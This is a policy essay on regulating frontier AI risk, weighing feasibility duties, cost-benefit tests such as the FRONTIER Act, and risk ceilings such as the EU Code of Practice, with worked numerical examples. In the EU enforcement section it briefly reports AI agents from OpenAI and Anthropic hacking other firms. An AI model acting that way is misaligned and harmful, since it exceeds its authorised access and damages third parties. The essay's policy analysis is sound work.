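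Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. A standing team would examine the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for private AI auditors yet. If one develops, accredited auditors could do some of the compliance checks, but the government would always decide whether a framework is good enough. Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI is automating their own research, and would report any major change within four business days.

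Senior officials could respond to dangers that the standards did not anticipate by ordering a developer to stop training or releasing a model, or to recall one already in service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

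The biggest difference from drinking-water law is that EPA can require no more than what is feasible. ARI's regulator would aim for adequacy instead of zero risk, and proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". ARI explains that a developer with stronger safeguards could prompt the government to raise the standard in a later cycle, which water law already allows. Read literally, though, the phrase would also let the regulator demand more than anyone has yet shown to be possible. ARI adds that when the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. In this respect, its blueprint is closer to a risk ceiling than the specimen law is, since the specimen law would let a developer with every required safeguard go ahead.

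In another respect, the blueprint could be weaker than the water law. Once the regulator judged a set of safeguards adequate, it would not clearly have to require better ones that were feasible. The blueprint's rule against lower safety margins is also less durable, because the rule would expire with the rest of the system.

### How well the case fits a few rich developers

Driesen developed his principle with industries in mind where a strict rule can force plants to close. The leading frontier developers, by contrast, spend billions, so the cost of filters, monitoring and security is unlikely to put them out of business. Driesen's limit on cost would therefore rarely apply to them, and the duty would come close to requiring everything technically possible.

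Supporters might welcome a rule that requires every safeguard a developer can afford, but it leaves the regulator without a clear place to stop. A developer that can afford 1,000 people to review suspicious conversations can probably afford 10,000, and each additional reviewer might catch something. A water utility would reach the limit of what its customers can pay long before a rich developer ran out of money. The statute would therefore need another limit, such as requiring an extra safeguard only if it would make a noticeable difference.

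With so few companies, it is unclear what counts as "widespread" shutdowns. If the law covers six developers and one would have to leave the market, a regulator could call that the loss of one weak firm or of a sixth of the industry.

A rule is more likely to stop the release of a model than to close a company. Courts have read the feasibility principle as allowing regulators to change how companies make a product, but not to eliminate the product. In a 1973 case about car emissions, an appeals court said that a standard could be feasible even if it limited the choice of models and engines, provided that manufacturers could generally meet the demand for new cars. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could keep one especially dangerous model off the market while customers still had others to use, but it could not treat a ban on all frontier models as a feasible safeguard.

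Some of the practical advantages shrink when the industry is small. One EPA rule covered 4,700 plants, and the agency could never have studied each plant's effect on its own river. An AI regulator could examine every frontier developer individually, as ARI proposes, so it has less need for a uniform rule. The best performer is also a less reliable benchmark when there are only five or six developers. If all of them neglect security, the best security in the industry may still be poor. EPA could sometimes look to plants in other industries or countries, and an AI regulator could borrow security practices from banks or the military, but it may find no comparable source for misuse filters.

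The argument for equal treatment is stronger for AI than it was for water pollution. A few AI companies are racing to release similar products, and each can see when a rival skimps on safeguards. They can also afford to fight a regulator for years, so it is more valuable to have a duty whose breach is easy to prove.

Driesen's contrast between concentrated harm and thinly spread cost holds only partly for AI. An AI catastrophe could kill a great many people, and a developer or its customers could pay for a filter without much hardship. But safeguards can also harm people. If a filter blocks a legitimate biologist or a regulator delays a useful model, a patient may die waiting for a treatment that would otherwise have arrived in time. That harm is as concentrated as a cancer from polluted water, and comparing the cost of a safeguard with the developer's earnings would leave it out.

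## The case for weighing risks against benefits instead

A cost-benefit test would count that patient because it includes all of a safeguard's drawbacks, such as delayed treatments. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) judged feasibility analysis against this kind of test and concluded that feasibility analysis "should have no place in government regulation".

### Too strict for some industries, too lax for others

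Masur and Posner argued that feasibility rules can be too strict or too lax because they don't weigh a precaution's cost against the harm it prevents. They can require a profitable industry to spend heavily on removing a tiny risk, because the expense won't close any plants. They can also let an industry that barely breaks even go on doing great harm, because a rule strict enough to stop it would drive companies out of business. Posner and Matthew Adler wrote that "a sufficiently harmful industry should be bankrupted" in an earlier book, quoted in Waisman's *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (2016).

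Masur and Posner tested their argument on two federal rules. One was the 2006 rule on hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer among workers who plate metal or make pigments. The old limit was 52 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) estimated that exposure at that level over a working life would kill between 101 and 351 of every 1,000 workers. OSHA (2006) cut the limit to 5 micrograms.

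The table shows OSHA's estimates for the six limits it considered, as Waisman reports them, in millions of 2003 dollars a year. Net benefits are based on the midpoint of the benefit range. They depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits.

| Limit | Cost (7% rate) | Range of benefits (7% rate) | Net benefit (7% rate) | Net benefit (3% rate) |
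|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112 | 13 to 162 | −24 | 56 |
| 10 | 170 | 25 to 328 | 6 | 165 |
| 5 (chosen) | 282 | 36 to 504 | −12 | 231 |
| 1 | 570 | 53 to 776 | −156 | 221 |
| 0.5 | 1,033 | 57 to 841 | −584 | −160 |
| 0.25 | 1,815 | 60 to 891 | −1,340 | −874 |

OSHA had first proposed a limit of 1. It dropped that proposal because compliance would have cost electroplaters 2.7 percent of their revenue and 65 percent of their profits, which it thought might change the structure of the industry. Its rule of thumb is that an industry can afford a standard costing less than 1 percent of revenue, a cutoff Masur and Posner considered arbitrary.

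At a discount rate of 7 percent, the best limit in the table is 10, so OSHA's choice of 5 was too strict. Going from 10 to 5 cost another $112 million a year and added benefits worth about $94 million. But at 3 percent, with benefits near the top of their range, the best limit is 1, so OSHA's choice was too lax. OSHA settled on 5 because of the affected industries' finances, not because of either calculation.

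The other rule dealt with air and water pollution from 158 pulp and paper mills. EPA expected its three options to close two, four or nine mills, and it chose the one that would close two. Feasibility doesn't explain why four closures, about 2.5 percent of the mills, would have been too many. To explain that, EPA would have had to estimate how much more harm the stricter option would prevent and decide whether this was worth two more closures.

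### Driesen's reply

In his 2011 reply, *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, Driesen objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. Masur and Posner call a rule too strict when its costs exceed its benefits, so any rule that departs from a cost-benefit test is wrong by definition.

Driesen offered an example in which an industry could prevent one painful death from cancer by spending $10 million. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, each buyer pays $10 more, and Driesen thinks the regulator clearly should require the spending. An agency using a cost-benefit test would probably refuse, because agencies usually value a life at less than $10 million. If the same expense would instead shut down much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, Driesen thinks a regulator could reasonably hesitate, but a simple comparison of dollars treats the two situations alike.

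The example favors him because the money saves a whole life. If the same money only reduced one person's risk of death by one in a thousand, each buyer would still pay $10, and the feasibility principle would require the spending unless the regulator first dismissed the risk as too small to regulate. That judgment brings back some of the weighing the principle was supposed to avoid.

Driesen is more convincing about how the two methods work in practice. With estimates at both discount rates included, the costs of five of the six chromium limits fell within the range of plausible benefits. OSHA therefore could not have used a cost-benefit test to choose between limits of 0.5 and 20, a fortyfold difference. It chose 5 through its feasibility analysis, because it thought any stricter limit threatened at least one industry. The costs of all three options for the paper mills also fell within the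 range of their benefits.

The estimates also leave agencies much discretion. Driesen notes that the value of a life could be $2.6 million or $42.3 million, depending on whether an agency uses studies of non-union workers or of unionized women. In a 1991 asbestos case, a court put the cost of EPA's ban at about $2 million to $4 million per life saved across the industry, then struck down the ban partly because the figure for asbestos pipe alone was $43 million to $76 million. By Driesen's account, EPA had banned no chemicals in the 20 years since under the law it had used for the asbestos ban.

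He nevertheless gave feasibility only qualified support. He accepted that it can leave very harmful substances underregulated, and that it cannot determine how many jobs should outweigh a life. He replied that Congress could pass stricter rules for particular hazards.

Waisman thinks Driesen's argument is really about fairness. Tightening the chromium limit from 10 to 5 lowered a worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. At OSHA's value of $6.8 million per life, this reduction was worth about $4,400 to each worker, while each consumer would pay less than $100. A consumer could not reasonably refuse to pay that amount to reduce a worker's risk this much, even if the total cost exceeded the total benefit.

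### A $400 million safeguard and a $5 billion risk

Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage. Its expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, is $50 million a year. Another safeguard would reduce the risk by a tenth and cost $400 million a year. It would prevent $5 million of expected loss a year, so each dollar of expected loss prevented would cost $80.

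The safeguard fails a cost-benefit test. It also fails a looser version, which Driesen attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that lets costs exceed benefits but not grossly. A duty to do whatever is feasible would require the safeguard, because it would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue 0.8 percent of that revenue, which OSHA would normally consider affordable. A power to loosen the limit, like the one EPA received in 1996, could prevent this result, but the specimen law does not include one.

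A defender of feasibility could reply that $400 million is only $4 a year for each of 100 million subscribers. But Waisman's argument about fairness doesn't help here, because the risk is spread even more thinly than the cost. A pandemic could kill almost anyone, whereas chromium endangered a small group of workers. If the catastrophe threatens all 340 million or so Americans equally, the safeguard is worth about 1.5 cents a year to each of them. At OSHA's value for a life, the safeguard's benefit equals saving less than one person a year, when it would have to save nearly 60 to justify spending $400 million.

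A feasibility standard can also be too lenient. Suppose another model has every safeguard the regulator could require but still carries an expected loss of $5 billion, perhaps from a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. Its expected benefit is $1 billion. The specimen law would allow the developer to release it, but a cost-benefit test would not, because the release would leave people $4 billion worse off on average.

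This seems the more serious problem for AI. Driesen tolerated some lax rules because strict ones would put many people out of work, but a developer can hold back one model without closing or laying anyone off. Waisman's defense doesn't cover the release either, because he would let a regulator stop at the feasible level only if the industry still does more good than harm at that level, counting fairness as well as total welfare.

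### The European version of feasibility

The European Union's AI Act includes a feasibility duty, though not for frontier models as such. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or judge borrowers. A provider must eliminate or reduce the risks it identifies "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Unlike the definition in US water law, this phrase doesn't mention cost. But the article limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, so even a system with every feasible safeguard could fail to comply.

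Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticized an earlier draft of the Act that required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". They thought a strict reading would be unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. They drew on the law of negligence, in which a court considers how likely and serious an injury was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. They did not think a provider's own calculation was enough, and wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say in which risks are acceptable.

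The final text replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and limited the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. These changes address part of their criticism, but Article 9 still doesn't require providers to compare costs with benefits. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 9 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

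### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main American proposal to weigh the benefits of frontier models against their risks. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two more members of each party. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's and has the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

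The model with the $5 billion risk and the $1 billion benefit would fail this test. But the bill doesn't require a developer to add every safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected loss of $5 billion, and the developer could halve that loss by spending $1 million. The benefits already outweigh the risk, so the developer would pass without spending the $1 million. A full cost-benefit test would require the spending, and so would a feasibility duty. The bill does require large developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted practices, which might expose an obvious omission.

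The duties depend on a developer's size. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report when deploying it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The benefit test applies only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

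A private company would apply that test. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations", and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. License applicants would have to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. As King explains, the verifier would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary every six months. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

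The government could intervene directly in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

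This emergency power doesn't depend on the benefit test, so the Secretary could suspend even a very useful model if the danger was imminent. But the summary describes no rule that requires a verifier's approval before release. If a model's benefits were too small to justify its risk but the risk was not imminent, the developer would face a critical report from its verifier, and perhaps a demand for corrective action, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power to suspend the model.

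Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King praises it for leaving technical standards to specialists, who can change them as models change. King also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" after describing the nearly 300-page draft that preceded it as "net-negative as written". Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including avoiding a patchwork of state laws. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, admitted the bill was "not perfect" and called it only a first step.

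Much of the criticism concerned the earlier draft. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed its limits on state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The new bill restricts the states less, but would still stop them from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties for catastrophic risk, the subject of California's SB 53. King objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

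The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act by then, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

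### Whose benefits and whose risks

A benefit test is only as good as the estimate of the benefits, and the FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't specify who makes it. It would probably be the verifier, relying heavily on the developer's own forecasts. The developer chooses its verifier, so a verifier that tends to believe optimistic forecasts may attract more clients. The threat of losing its license discourages such leniency, but perhaps only weakly. A catastrophe would lead people to ask whether the verifier underestimated the risk, but hardly anyone will check whether it overestimated the benefit when a promised cure for cancer never arrives.

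Even an honest verifier would have to decide what to compare the model with. Suppose customers get $19 billion of value from a developer's current model and would get $20 billion from its replacement. The replacement adds only $1 billion, but the bill refers to the benefits of "a frontier model", which could mean the whole $20 billion. A replacement with an expected loss of $5 billion would pass if the verifier counted the whole $20 billion, but fail if the verifier counted only the added $1 billion.

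The bill also seems to count any anticipated benefit, but the only harm the verifier weighs is catastrophic risk. If criminals used a model for a million small frauds, the losses could exceed $1 billion without any single incident coming near the threshold. The risk of a catastrophe is also much harder to estimate than the harm from chromium, for which OSHA had data on exposed workers.

The method is even harder to apply to human extinction. At OSHA's $6.8 million per life, the lives of all 8.2 billion or so people would be valued at about $56 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of $56 billion, enough to forbid most models. At one in a billion, the expected loss would be $56 million, and almost any useful model would pass. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell these probabilities apart. The bill might not count such a small chance at all,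 because it defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material".

The $6.8 million figure is a poor guide to extinction. Economists derive such figures from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and Driesen points out that a person who knew she was going to die might not accept any price. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. An analyst could treat extinction as an infinite loss instead, but then any chance of it, however small, would be reason to forbid a model. If the model might also help prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity, the risk and the benefit would both be infinite, and comparing them would be meaningless.

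A feasibility standard doesn't remove this uncertainty. A regulator who required the best available safeguards and then allowed the release would be accepting an unknown chance of extinction without estimating it. A cost-benefit test at least requires someone to put a number on that chance, which others can dispute.

The people who benefit from a model may also not be the people it puts at risk. A developer's shareholders and customers receive most of the early benefits, while an engineered pandemic could kill people in countries where hardly anyone uses the model. Waisman describes the legal scholar Gregory Keating's idea of a "community of risk", in which people endanger one another to roughly the same degree and all gain from being free to do so. Drivers on public roads are the standard example. A farmer who never uses AI is not in that position, though she might eventually benefit if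 a model helped researchers develop a better malaria vaccine. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could approve a model whose benefits go entirely to its paying customers, as long as those benefits outweigh the risk to everyone else.

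## The case for a ceiling on risk that applies whatever is feasible

A risk ceiling limits the total risk that a developer may impose on other people, which neither a duty to use feasible safeguards nor a benefit test does. A developer that cannot get below the ceiling has to stop.

### Why a feasible limit never tells anyone to stop

A feasibility duty requires a company to match the best safeguards that anyone can achieve. The company may have to add a filter or improve its security, but it never has to give up the activity, because once it meets that standard, it has complied.

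That is tolerable for water, which a town has to have. If a utility shut off the supply because it couldn't get PFOA below 4.0 parts per trillion, its customers would be much worse off. Most contaminants also come from outside the utility. PFOA comes from factories and firefighting foam, and arsenic often comes from the rock around a well. Utilities create some contaminants themselves, such as disinfection by-products, but undisinfected water is more dangerous.

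A frontier developer creates the hazard by training a model, and can choose not to train or release it. If the developer holds a new model back, its customers still have the models they already use. Suppose the best available safeguards leave a 1 in 20 chance that a new model helps someone start a pandemic. Even if nobody knows how to make the model safer, the developer can avoid that risk by not releasing it. But a law that required only the best available safeguards would allow the release.

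A duty to use the best feasible safeguards would not stop any release unless non-release counted as a safeguard, in which case it could ban every model with any catastrophic risk. To avoid both outcomes, the law would also need to set a limit on acceptable risk.

The best current safeguards leave some risk. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, government bodies and outside organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic considered these safeguards substantially more effective than those on any earlier model, but it suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant and thought that someone would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually.

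A ceiling might also give developers a stronger reason to invent safeguards. A developer that finds a better but more expensive method under a feasibility duty gives the regulator grounds to require it, whereas under a ceiling that method might be the only way to get a profitable model onto the market.

### Ceilings in air pollution, nuclear power and aviation

In 1990, Congress added a second test of this kind to the Clean Air Act, through health-based rules for toxic air pollution. Under section 112(f), EPA must examine the remaining risk within eight years of setting a technology standard for an industry. If the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA must issue a further standard. However, a federal appeals court held in 2008 that the further standard need not bring the risk down to that level.

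EPA makes this decision in two steps, which it first set out in a 1989 rule on benzene. It first decides whether the risk is acceptable, without considering cost, and normally treats a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 as the upper limit. It then decides how much further to go to provide an "ample margin of safety", now considering cost and feasibility. An industry that already uses the required technology may therefore have to cut its emissions again, and if the risk is unacceptable, it must do so regardless of cost. EPA has often missed the eight-year deadline for this decision, and eight years would be far too long for AI.

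British regulators combine a ceiling on risk with the duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They divide risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is intolerable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. In the middle band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. In the lowest band, regulators usually ask for no further reduction. For nuclear power, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

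Those figures don't suit catastrophes well, because they don't distinguish between one death and thousands. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if the chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. California's AI law happens to use almost the same casualty threshold.

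The strictest of these numbers comes from aviation. Ziosi and colleagues report that the chance of a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from experience, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with roughly a tenth of those coming from failures in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 such potential failures and divided the resulting risk, one in ten million per flight-hour, among them.

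The table applies the British figure of 1 in 5,000 to three imaginary AI models. In each case, the catastrophe would kill more than 50 people and do $500 billion of damage.

| Model | Duty to use the best available safeguards | Benefits must outweigh the risk | Ceiling of 1 in 5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feasible safeguard, 1 in 100 risk a year, $1 billion of benefits a year | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
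| Every feasible safeguard, 1 in 100 risk a year, $10 billion of benefits a year | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| One affordable safeguard missing, 1 in 100,000 risk a year, $10 billion of benefits a year | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Only a ceiling would stop the second model. The third shows why a ceiling alone is not enough, since a developer whose risk is already below it would have no legal reason to buy even a cheap safeguard. The British rule and the Clean Air Act both avoid this problem by keeping a duty to reduce risk even when it is already below the ceiling.

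A ceiling can also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the operator. Under a feasibility duty, the regulator must find that a safeguard is available. In several hazardous British industries, the operator must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces this practice to the nuclear industry in 1965 and criticizes the versions that AI researchers have proposed. Those versions tend to be made when a model is about to be released and to rely on tests that found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their work, but their main evidence of safety is the series of design decisions that made a failure unlikely.

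### What AI developers use in place of a number

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered numeric ceilings on AI risk. Such a ceiling might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

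The safety group SaferAI wanted companies to go further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its proposal. A company would first state the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then match each dangerous level of capability with a measurable level of protection and explain why that protection keeps the risk below the maximum. If it couldn't achieve that protection, it would pause development or deployment.

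Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria from this proposal. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most left themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development. The low scores show that an outsider would struggle to tell when a company had broken its promise. They don't prove that the companies behaved recklessly, because SaferAI was grading their documents instead of their conduct, and against its own ideal.

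Capability thresholds also cannot fully replace a limit on risk. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, they often omit outside factors such as the threats a model will face. Two models with the same knowledge of biology would reach the same threshold even if one was available to anybody and the other only to 20 vetted laboratories.

Many developers instead ask how much risk a model adds to some baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 when it said that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use. Such comparisons can keep risk from rising if the baseline stays fixed. But if each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. A fixed ceiling would eventually stop the increase.

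### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has loosely joined the two ideas. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations might soon cover hundreds of models.

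The first idea is a duty to keep up with the best methods. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code recognize that they will often need measures that are at least "state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The wording is firmest for their evaluations and their methods for estimating risk. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. This is weaker than the requirement in American water law.

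The second idea is that the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to make this decision. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

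If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before the model goes on sale, the company must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of its decision and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

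The developer in the biological weapons example would therefore have to make this judgment even with all four safeguards running. The Code has a ceiling on risk but gives no number for it. Each company proposes its own ceiling and may express its estimate of the risk as a word such as "moderate". Two companies with equally dangerous models could follow their own criteria and reach opposite conclusions, unless the AI Office stepped in.

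The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use these powers only if those are not enough.

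The AI Office quickly took its first formal step, sending developers requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described a more serious case, in which the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have fined anyone or taken a model off the market so far.

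### The American release restrictions of June 2026

The US government stopped a frontier model within hours in June 2026, although it had no published definition of an unacceptable risk. At the start of that month, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a way of reviewing models before release. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary".

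Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and released Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. The order was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

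The two sides explained the controls differently. The administration feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the order contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed.

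By then the administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. At first, only around 20 government-approved companies had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Sol, the most powerful version, had not crossed the "Cyber Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore applying a stricter standard than OpenAI's, or a different one. It lifted the restrictions in early July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official denying that the company had ever needed permission.

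These events support the claim that a new AI model, unlike water, is something people can do without. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and its users could turn to Anthropic's other models or to those of its rivals. But De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that every organization that depended on the models discovered without warning that the government could have a critical supplier switched off. A hospital whose records system had depended on a model for two years would suffer more from losing it than a hospital still waiting for its launch. A ceiling will therefore do less damage if the regulator applies it before a model is released.

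An undisclosed ceiling also gives developers little guidance. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw as narrow as the one it had been told about, no frontier developer could release a new model. The company still supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would let a developer make the government justify an emergency order.

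De Mooy thinks the government could publish a threshold without revealing its secrets. For decades, export rules have specified the strength of encryption that triggers controls, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The AI equivalent would be a public list of the abilities that trigger a review. De Mooy would also set a maximum length for each review and let the developer release the model when time ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

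### Arbitrary numbers and displaced development

A ceiling doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a model is above or below it. Aviation regulators had an accident record to work from, whereas estimates of AI risk rest on much weaker evidence. If one competent analyst puts a model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 500 and another puts it at 1 in 50,000, a regulator applying a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 will have to decide which analyst to believe, and the number will only make that decision look more objective.

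The law could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, so that uncertainty counted against release. Applied strictly, this would probably stop every frontier model, because no developer could prove today that the risk was below 1 in 5,000. The European approach is more practical: it uses measurable abilities as a proxy for risk and adds a margin for error. A ceiling enforced this way could not distinguish a risk of 1 in 4,000 from one of 1 in 6,000, but it might still catch a model with a 1 in 20 risk, the kind of case that makes a duty based only on feasibility so hard to defend.

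The drafters would also have to decide what the ceiling applies to. If it applied to each model, the combined risk could grow with the number of models. For example, if six developers each had four models in service, and each model carried a separate risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 200 a year. A ceiling on the whole industry would limit the combined risk, but the regulator would then have to divide the permitted risk among competitors, and there might be none left for a new company.

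A ceiling can be so strict that officials avoid using it. Before 1990, the Clean Air Act told EPA to protect the public from toxic air pollutants with an ample margin of safety. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, that could have meant zero emissions and the closure of whole industries. Many scholars think this is one reason EPA listed so few pollutants. An AI regulator that had to ban a popular model whenever its estimated risk exceeded the ceiling would be under great pressure to find an estimate just below it.

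The remaining objection is that a ban in one country may shift development to another. A country that grounds an unsafe aircraft keeps it out of its own skies, but a European order to withdraw a model would not protect Europeans from a pandemic that someone started with the same model elsewhere. If a foreign rival soon released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the country that imposed the ban would have given up the banned model's benefits and might face a greater risk than before. A feasibility duty can also push companies abroad by raising their costs, but a ban gives them a much stronger reason to leave.

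How serious this is depends on how far behind rivals are and how long the stop lasts. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, a developer could spend a month strengthening a filter without losing its lead. An indefinite ban would give the rival time to catch up, unless its own government had adopted a similar ceiling.

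## Who decides which safeguards are feasible

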